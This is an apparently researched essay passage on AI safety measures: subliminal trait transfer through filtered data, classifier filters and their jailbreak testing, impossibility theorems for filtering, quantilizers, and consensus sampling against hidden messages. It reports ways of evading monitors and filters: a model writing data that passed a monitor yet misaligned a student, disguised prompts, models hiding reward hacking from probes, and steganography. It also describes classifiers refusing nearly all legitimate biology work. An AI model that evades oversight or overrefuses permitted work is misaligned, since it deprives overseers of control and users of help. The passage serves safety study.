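A reader can at least see reasoning about tests, but a student model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats. It then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

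The filter works as designed, since none of the accepted lists mentions an animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same effect has appeared with code and written reasoning.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. A short calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose that both start with the same weights, and that earlier training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs change with the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step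 and the teacher's change is therefore a positive multiple of

**Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0**

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The step may still not reproduce the trait, because it may capture other parts of the change. If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and nothing guarantees that the student's step will overlap with the teacher's change. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind and found no transfer between independently initialised models.

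The calculation does not directly cover a teacher that has the student's exact weights and differs only in its prompt. For that case, Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all the effect, and adding it without the prompt was enough to pass on the trait. The student learned a similar vector, which affected both its numbers and its answers about animals.

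### Is the training method responsible?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. The rank, which sets the size of these smaller matrices, limits how complex the correction can be. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

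In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, each using 10,000 number lists, transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512, close to the untrained model's 9%. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

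This evidence comes from a few open models and mostly concerns preferences for animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether LoRA explains those results.

The pattern also depends on the training settings. In the same Qwen model, the drop at low ranks disappears if the learning rate is tuned for each rank. High ranks and full fine-tuning also pass on the trait, but they need far more distinct examples, in some cases hundreds of thousands, and repeating the same 10,000 lists works much less well.

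Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For students trained on number lists, the table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical gain when it did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
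|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates are well above chance, so a shared base model isn't necessary either. But in Pythia models, the median gain was more than 40 times as large with the same base model as with one that had different starting weights and data order. In OLMo models, the corresponding gains were 9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 points with a different one. Many of the strongest results across Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

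Calling subliminal learning a LoRA artefact is therefore an overstatement, but Nief and colleagues' description of it as fragile is better supported. Transfer through numbers is weak between most pairs of different models, and it varies greatly with the trait and the training settings. Experiments with number lists may also understate the risk from ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering. Such text can carry a trait through its subject matter and choice of words, which different models interpret in similar ways.

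In some forms of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which text filters don't examine. Tang and colleagues tested whether a preference for an animal could pass to students this way, using text that the students wrote themselves, with references to the animal removed. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, removing animal names from those words greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student were the same model.

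Most of these traits were harmless. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples, but developers who distil models often have that much data. They may also prefer a teacher from the same family, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where Llama-2 was the better judge of its own summaries. Choosing such a teacher can improve the data but also make hidden traits more likely to transfer.

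### Judging the whole set

Suppose a certain number appears in 11% of a biased teacher's lists and 10% of an unbiased teacher's. A filter that discarded every list containing it would keep 89% of the biased teacher's lists and 90% of the unbiased teacher's. The filter would be almost useless, because its ratio in the odds rule would be about 1.01. But in 10,000 lists from the biased teacher, the number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and chance would usually change the count by only about 30. The difference is therefore clear in the whole set, although it can't be seen in any single list.

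Tang and colleagues showed that differences in number frequencies can carry a trait. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any meaningful order, yet the new data kept 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, though only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so order seems to matter more in those models. Restoring normal frequencies might therefore protect some student models but not others.

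More data helps with random errors but makes a consistent bias worse. In Feng and colleagues' model, the correct labels in a large set outweigh scattered mistakes. When a small bias runs through the whole set, nothing in the data offsets it, and a larger set gives the student model more evidence of it.

The filter itself can introduce such a bias. Suppose a developer takes an ordinary set of paired answers, keeps only the 5% of pairs for which a prompt about loving owls would most strengthen the ranking, and trains a small model on them. The model can develop a preference for owls even though no biased teacher wrote the answers.

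Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for hidden biases in whole datasets of ordinary text. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the values for clean answers, and compared the result with a wide range of topics. The method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier defences had not reliably detected or removed these biases, even when the defender knew what to look for.

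Detecting a bias in this way doesn't identify which examples to remove. The developer may have to discard the whole set and use another teacher, replacing the proposer instead of filtering its candidates.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from the training data, the model to be trained and the situations it will be tested in. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance. Editing real training data based on these forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether it improved the models' actual behaviour.

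*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which a model was instructed to defeat a training-data monitor. The model could eventually write data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

The developer can still test the student, whatever the filter's results. A useful control is a second student given the same training on data from an unbiased teacher, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The test should use the actual student, because a teacher that barely affects one model may strongly affect another. For example, one partly trained version of Pythia passed on its preference more strongly to later versions than to a copy of itself.

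The test should also match the conditions in which the model will be used. Half of the answers from Nief and colleagues' student model mentioned wolves when the system prompt was the same as in training, but only 13% did without that prompt. A developer who tested without the prompt could easily have missed the change.

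## Putting a separate filter around an untrusted model

A developer can pass every output of a deployed model through a separate filter. The model is the proposer, the filter is the selector, and users see only what the filter accepts. A developer might distrust the model because users could ask it for dangerous help, or because the model could have harmful aims of its own. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer trusts screens the work of a stronger one that may be misaligned.

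Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that filters appeal to developers because, when a weakness is discovered after release, updating a filter costs far less than retraining the model. But a filter usually has to be smaller and faster than the model, so a weaker system checks the output of a stronger one. A filter of this kind checks the content of an output, unlike methods that compare the probabilities several models assign to it.

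### A filter with published error rates

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A probe of the guarded model's internal activity scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score is high enough, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether it is blocked. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

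To measure refusals, the researchers ran the filter for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Some of these may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of requests were harmless but flagged. Most flags could still be mistakes. If ten requests in a million are harmful and the filter catches all ten, 490 of the 500 requests it flags are harmless.

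Paid testers measured the protection by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They needed one strategy that would work on eight questions about such weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs.

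| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Requests flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

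The clearest result is the reduction in compute. An earlier published version of the first design added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the version in the table added about the same amount, the final system adds about 1%.

The gain in protection is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the third design's rate, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first design's rate, they would have had a 12% chance. No tester found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions from the final system. No tester in the paid programme found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

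A rate per attempt mainly measures how hard a weakness is to find. The one successful strategy took about 30 hours to find, but an attacker who knew it could reuse it immediately.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested filters on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and much better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, so adding the probe provided more new information than adding a second classifier.

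### When the same text can be harmless or harmful

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to a weapon. People who work in a sensitive field can be refused much more often. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, but a somewhat worse one.

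Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", under which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model was more capable at cybersecurity. A more capable proposer can make each false acceptance more dangerous, so its developer may tolerate more false rejections to prevent a false acceptance.

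At launch, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a classifier retrained with more detailed rules about harmless uses cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The retrained classifier still blocked much professional research, including virology and toxicology.

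*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a classifier could block less by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by becoming more lenient.

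Repairing a filter can also increase false rejections. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything Fable had done in the report. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

Some of these errors would remain even if the classifier correctly identified what each request asked for. A security tester with a client's permission and a criminal may ask for the same program to break into the same kind of server. Anthropic explains that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. If the texts are identical, the ratio in the odds rule is 1, and the filter will either block both or allow both at any threshold.

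Biology has the same problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the microbe it is meant to protect against. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a partial answer, in which organisations apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Verification adds information that the text does not contain, but it also moves some of the risk to the people who check applicants.

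### What the impossibility theorems assume

Better training data and more computing power might fix many of a filter's mistakes, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter outside a model can make it safe. They prove separate theorems for filters that read prompts and filters that read outputs, and restate them in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

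The theorem on prompt filters concerns a model that gives harmful answers to some prompts. The filter's designers may test this model, but the filter can't use the model's weights or architecture. The filter also has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. The innocent prompts must be varied, like real users' questions.

The filter must also be much faster than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, give the formal condition. If the model takes about t steps for each word or part of a word, the theorem covers filters whose number of sequential steps is well below

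**t^ε**

for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If t is a million and ε is one half, for example, t^ε is a thousand. Only steps that have to follow one another count, so a filter can't escape the theorem by using more processors in parallel.

The remaining assumption, from cryptography, is that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set number of sequential steps to solve. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have several candidates. A quantum computer could break the best-known one, from 1996, though perhaps not some newer ones.

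Given these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model, and a way of writing prompts for it, that defeats every such filter. The model behaves normally with almost all innocent users. The prompts lead it to give harmful answers, but no filter that fast can distinguish them from innocent prompts. A filter that accepts 99.9% of innocent prompts would therefore accept about 99.9% of these harmful ones, which again makes the ratio in the odds rule about 1.

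Two further theorems cover prompt filters that run for longer than the model. One relies on a weaker cryptographic assumption and the other on a different one, but both require the model to help the attacker, either through a shared secret or by having a public encryption key.

The theorem on output filters applies even when the filter runs for longer than the model, within the limits of what cryptographers call efficient computation. The filter sees both the prompt and the answer. The theorem also uses a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to evaluate than either takes to run. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of this measure as a judgment based on what an output eventually causes in the world.

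They prove that for any model there is a second model, about equally fast, and a measure of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. This result also depends on time-lock puzzles.

### What follows for real filters

The theorems show that filters fail for certain models, which the proofs construct for the purpose. Quanta Magazine goes further and concludes that there always seems to be a way through, whatever filter a developer builds. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the prompt theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. The attacker and the model need not share a secret, but the model must respond to the disguised prompts in an unusual way, which an honestly trained model may not do.

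Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work whatever model it surrounds, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This is a good answer to a regulator who wants a guarantee for a model of unknown origin. A developer, however, knows how it trained the model and can test it for unusual behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that such evidence is worthless, though it may be unreliable.

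They also point out that attacks that look contrived on paper have later succeeded in practice. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a type of flaw that once seemed a theoretical edge case. The example is a reason to take contrived attacks seriously, though it can't show how often they succeed in practice.

Experiments on real models give only limited support. The 2026 version reports a test of two small filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that they took extra work to read, Llama Guard let through 66–88% and ShieldGemma 78–92%.

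The increase for Llama Guard fits the idea that a filter can miss what it can't decode. But Llama Guard, with 8 billion parameters, is larger than two of the three models it guarded in the experiment, so a lack of computing power relative to the model can't be the whole explanation. ShieldGemma's failure on most of the undisguised prompts suggests that it was simply a poor filter. Ball and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which disguised requests worked against several commercial models, including Gemini and DeepSeek. By their account, those requests defeated the models' own safety training, so the study is evidence about alignment in general rather than external filters specifically.

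Another weakness of the output theorem is that its proof constructs the measure of harm along with the model. If harm means something that a filter can recognise in the text, such as plain instructions for making a nerve agent, the theorem doesn't apply. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build in that case, but argue that the consequences of AI outputs will become harder to judge as systems become more powerful. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

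That kind of harm is realistic and hard to detect, but a filter with more time, or with facts about the clients, might discover whom the plan excludes. No efficient filter could detect the harmful outputs in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that some harms can be impossible to find by inspection, but it doesn't show that these include the harms people worry about.

In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues say that output filters fail when they have less computing power than whoever uses the output. This fits a determined attacker, who could spend a week decoding an answer that the filter had to judge in a second. But people can recognise many dangerous instructions by reading them, so Ball and colleagues go too far when they say that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to carry it out in the world.

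Using both kinds of filter also catches some attacks that a single filter would miss. A disguised prompt may get past a prompt filter and still produce a plainly harmful answer, which an output filter can catch. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks that hid a request in a long prompt often became detectable once the model began to answer. Other attacks produced answers that looked harmless without the prompt. Their newer classifiers therefore read the prompt and the answer together.

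A filter might also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for this approach, but only for edits that a suitable watermark (a hidden signal in the text) can survive. They note that no known watermark survives every edit. A filter that rewrites prompts heavily enough could fall outside the theorem's scope, but it might also change the meaning of an innocent user's prompt.

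### Access to the model's internals

None of the theorems covers a filter that can read the model's weights or internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude from this that government auditors should have access to the internals of the models they examine. The theorems don't show that such access would be enough, but they don't rule it out.

The probe in Anthropic's system already has this kind of access. It also needs very little extra computation, because it reuses what the model computed while writing its answer. For one open model, Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

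This matters for the boldest claim in the 2026 version, that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. A probe can use all of the model's computation while adding almost nothing to it. The prompt theorem does not establish the claim for external filters either. In the example where the model takes a million steps, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than a thousand, so it does not apply to a filter that takes 100,000, a tenth as many as the model.

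Using a probe to read a model's internals takes little compute, but it has its own risks. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, models trained against a probe learned kinds of reward hacking that the probe often missed. Anthropic's testers could change only their prompts, not the model, so a developer who suspects the model itself would need to test the probe on models deliberately trained to evade it.

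### A guardrail without goals

If a weak filter can't be trusted and a strong one might have harmful aims, a developer could try to build a strong filter with no aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world by Bayesian inference, weighing possible explanations by how well they fit the evidence, without pursuing goals or taking actions.

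As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would evaluate each action an AI agent proposed, and the pipeline would block or replace any action whose risk of harm was above a set threshold. The Scientist AI could also examine the agent during training, suggest safer changes and create difficult tests. Bengio and colleagues don't promise complete safety. They say more research is needed, especially on agents that hide their goals, and expect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers design the agent itself.

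Ball and colleagues argue that this proposal faces a dilemma. If the Scientist AI is much weaker than the agent, their prompt theorem shows that it can't reliably block every harmful prompt. If it is as capable as the agent, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a guardrail has to be, there seems to be no reason to use the untrusted agent, because the Scientist AI would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run.

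They make a similar objection to having one Scientist AI suggest experiments while a more powerful one checks them for safety. The output theorem implies that even the more powerful one may miss some dangers. And if Scientist AIs are trustworthy by design, the first one should not need a checker.

Bengio and colleagues argue that society may deploy powerful agents whether or not doing so is wise. A guardrail would then be useful even if a world without such agents would be safer. This is a reason to build one, but it doesn't show that the guardrail would work.

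The dilemma also conflates the ability to predict harm with the ability to carry out a task. A Scientist AI might judge an agent's plan for running a factory as well as the agent could, but it could not run the factory without goals and the power to act. Giving it those would remove what was supposed to make it trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues do suggest that the safest agent might start from a Scientist AI with its own guardrails. To that extent, they agree with their critics that a filter around an arbitrary agent is not the best design.

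The objection to a second Scientist AI assumes that a system is either trustworthy or not. If one in a thousand of the first system's experiments is dangerous, and the second system accepts nearly all safe experiments but only a tenth of dangerous ones, then about one in ten thousand accepted experiments would be dangerous. The second system can therefore be worth having even when the first is already quite safe. The benefit would be smaller if both systems made the same errors.

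Ball and colleagues also argue that judging harm can require agency, because sometimes the only way to learn an action's effects is to carry it out. But a guardrail that can't predict an action's effects can reject it instead. Rejecting everything uncertain would be safer but much less useful, as biologists found with the first version of Fable 5. The 2026 version of Ball and colleagues' paper leaves the argument about Scientist AI out of its main text.

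A selector doesn't always have to be as capable as the proposer. Lean's kernel, for example, only has to check steps that the proposer supplies. A guardrail could also require an agent to prove that its action is safe, as the proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI do. The theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to filters that must accept nearly all innocent requests, with or without supporting evidence. It would still be difficult to define harm.

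## Accepting only what several models would produce

A filter that judges content can't stop harm that inspection doesn't reveal, so some methods use probabilities instead. A language model can compute the probability that it would write a given text, even one that another model wrote. If a pipeline never returns any output much more often than a safe model would, harmful outputs stay rare even when nobody can recognise them.

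### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an early method of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. It ranks these actions by a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random according to their weights.

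Let D(y) be the probability of output y under the trusted distribution. The outputs that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other outputs get a probability of zero. For every output, therefore,

**P(quantilizer returns y) ≤ D(y) / q**

Multiplying both sides by the harm that y would do, and adding up over all outputs, gives

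**expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted distribution) / q**

With q at 1%, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one trusted output in a million is harmful, the quantilizer returns a harmful output at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every harmful output scores in the top 1%. The bound holds even if the selector is badly wrong.

Best-of-n with 100 candidates has the same limit, by the n·p bound. MIRI reports that quantilization is the best of all methods with a given limit. No output's probability may exceed D(y)/q, so the average score is highest when the top-scoring outputs get that maximum, as they do under quantilization. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

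A pipeline can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates from a trusted distribution and returning one of the top 100 at random. Each output is then at most 100 times as likely as under that distribution. Returning the single best candidate would raise that limit to 10,000 times.

### Which distribution to trust, and how far to select

The bound doesn't show whether the trusted distribution is safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, points out that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human writing and prompted for a good person's plan. But the model might produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good.

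The choice of q depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one trusted output in a million is harmful and the developer will accept one in 10,000 from the pipeline, q must be at least 1%. If 1% of trusted outputs are harmful, then with the same q, up to 100% of the pipeline's outputs could be harmful. Even with q at 1, the pipeline is only as safe as the distribution it samples from.

The post argues that quantilizers offer little, because lowering q, which strengthens selection, makes the output both more useful and more dangerous. A brilliant plan for a new medicine and a plan from a deceptive AI may both be rare in the distribution, and strong selection makes both more likely. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with a system that maximises a score, and that they are safer than such a system if the distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection.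 This reply is fair, but it limits the method to tasks that the trusted model could already do occasionally.

The bound covers only harm, whereas people often trust a distribution because its benefits outweigh its harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses the case where the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose that 99% of ordinary actions bring an unmeasured benefit worth 100, and 1% do unmeasured harm worth 9,900. The two cancel out on average, so the distribution looks acceptable, but a quantilizer with q at 1% might pick only the harmful actions. Larger unmeasured benefits can mask larger harms, and Carey shows that if the benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

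Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the score leaned and fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations, and they did better than the maximisers on all three tasks.

Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q at 1% did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A network trained on a limited number of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not hold for it. A reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

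MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes ten decisions in a row with q at 50%, each decision is at most twice as likely as under the trusted distribution, but a particular sequence of ten can be 1,024 times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence, the limit for a single decision understates the risk. Quantilizing whole sequences would keep the limit at a factor of two but would require a trusted distribution over them.

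### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer needs one distribution that its developer knows to be safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace this with a weaker requirement. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The others may be unreliable or even adversarial. For each prompt, the pipeline works as follows:

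1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly that candidate.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the candidate with that probability.
4. If the candidate is rejected, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give a candidate probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%, the average of the two lowest is 10.5% and the average of all three is 17%, so the pipeline accepts it 62% of the time (10.5/17). If they give it 90%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the pipeline accepts it only 0.5% of the time. A candidate that one model is very likely to write and the others would hardly ever write is suspicious, regardless of its content.

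In a talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai (2025) notes that people can't make this comparison. Nobody can look at a picture of a cat and work out the probability that they would have drawn exactly that picture.

The proof of safety is short. In any one round, the chance that the pipeline draws a particular output is the average of all k probabilities. The chance that it then accepts the output is the average of the s lowest, divided by that same average of all k. Multiplying the two cancels the average of all k, so

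**P(a round returns y) = average of the s lowest probabilities of y**

The average of the s lowest can't be higher than the average over any other s models, including the safest s. Adding up over all harmful outputs, the chance that a round returns a harmful one is at most the average risk of the safest s models. With at most R rounds,

**risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models**

This holds for every prompt and every definition of harm, so nobody has to write a definition down.

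Suppose one of the three models is adversarial and always writes the same harmful answer, while each safe model would write that answer once in a million times. The pipeline picks the adversarial model in a third of rounds, but then accepts its answer only about three times in a million. A round therefore returns the harmful answer about once in a million times, and ten rounds return it at most once in 100,000 times.

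If the safe models produce harmful outputs 5% of the time, the same ten rounds give a limit of 50%, which is too high to be useful. Adam Kalai mentions 5% as a possible rate at which people can talk today's models into misbehaving. He sees the method as a defence against harms that an aligned model would almost never cause, such as deliberately planting a hidden flaw in a program.

In the SusVibes tests, more than half of Claude Fable 5.1's working solutions were insecure, with no sign of sabotage. Consensus sampling offers no useful limit on ordinary mistakes like these, because several honest models could easily make the same ones.

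### Overlap and abstention

A pipeline that never answers is safe but useless, so the method's value depends on how often it abstains, which depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. If one model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and another answers "yes" 40% and "no" 60%, their overlap is 40% + 30% = 70%. Overlap ranges from zero, for models that would never write the same thing, to 100%, for identical models.

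Let Z be the chance that a single round returns an answer. The pipeline abstains if none of its R rounds returns one, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by their number, s, whatever the other models do. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, Z is at least 10%, so the pipeline abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ.

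Overlap also tightens the limit on risk. Later rounds happen only if earlier ones returned nothing, so the risk is at most

**(1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ) / Z**

times the average risk of the safest s models. This number is never more than R or 1/Z. The table applies both formulas to two safe models and one adversarial one, using the lowest possible Z.

| Overlap of the safe models | Abstention, R = 10 | Risk multiplied by at most, R = 10 | Abstention, R = 100 | Risk multiplied by at most, R = 100 |
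|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 2.0 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 35% | 6.5 | less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 2% | 90% | 9.6 | 37% | 63 |
| 0.2% | 99% | 10 | 90% | 95 |

Extra rounds almost eliminate abstention and add little risk when the safe models overlap a lot. If they overlap very little, the pipeline still usually abstains, and the limit on risk rises almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

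Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that abstains less often has a weaker worst-case limit on risk, so a better acceptance rule can't remove this trade-off.

Choosing s involves a similar trade-off, because a lower s ties the pipeline's risk to fewer, safer models but makes it less likely to accept anything. With s at 1, one safe model is enough to keep the limit on risk low, but one adversary can make the pipeline abstain every time by giving zero probability to whatever the others write. If s is higher than the number of safe models, the average includes an unsafe model and the limit may be too high to be useful.

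### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text or images. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts, such as one for a lighthouse in a storm. Two sources generated ordinary images. A third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its 150 images. These images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all of them.

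Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. The table compares how often consensus sampling abstained with the rate the formula predicts.

| Rounds allowed | Abstained, of 30 prompts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% |

The prediction is simple here because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave zero probability to every image but its own. Each round therefore had a 50% chance of returning an image. With four rounds, none of the 30 prompts ended in an abstention, but this was partly luck, since it had about a 14% chance of happening. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the method works as designed, but it avoids the main practical difficulty of finding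 separate models that overlap.

Another experiment used strings of 64 random bits. One safe source produced ones and zeros equally often, the other produced ones 52% of the time, and an unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits. The method suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, as the theory predicts, because a safe source matches a one-bit secret by chance about half the time but a 16-bit secret only about once in 65,000 tries.

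### Models that rarely agree

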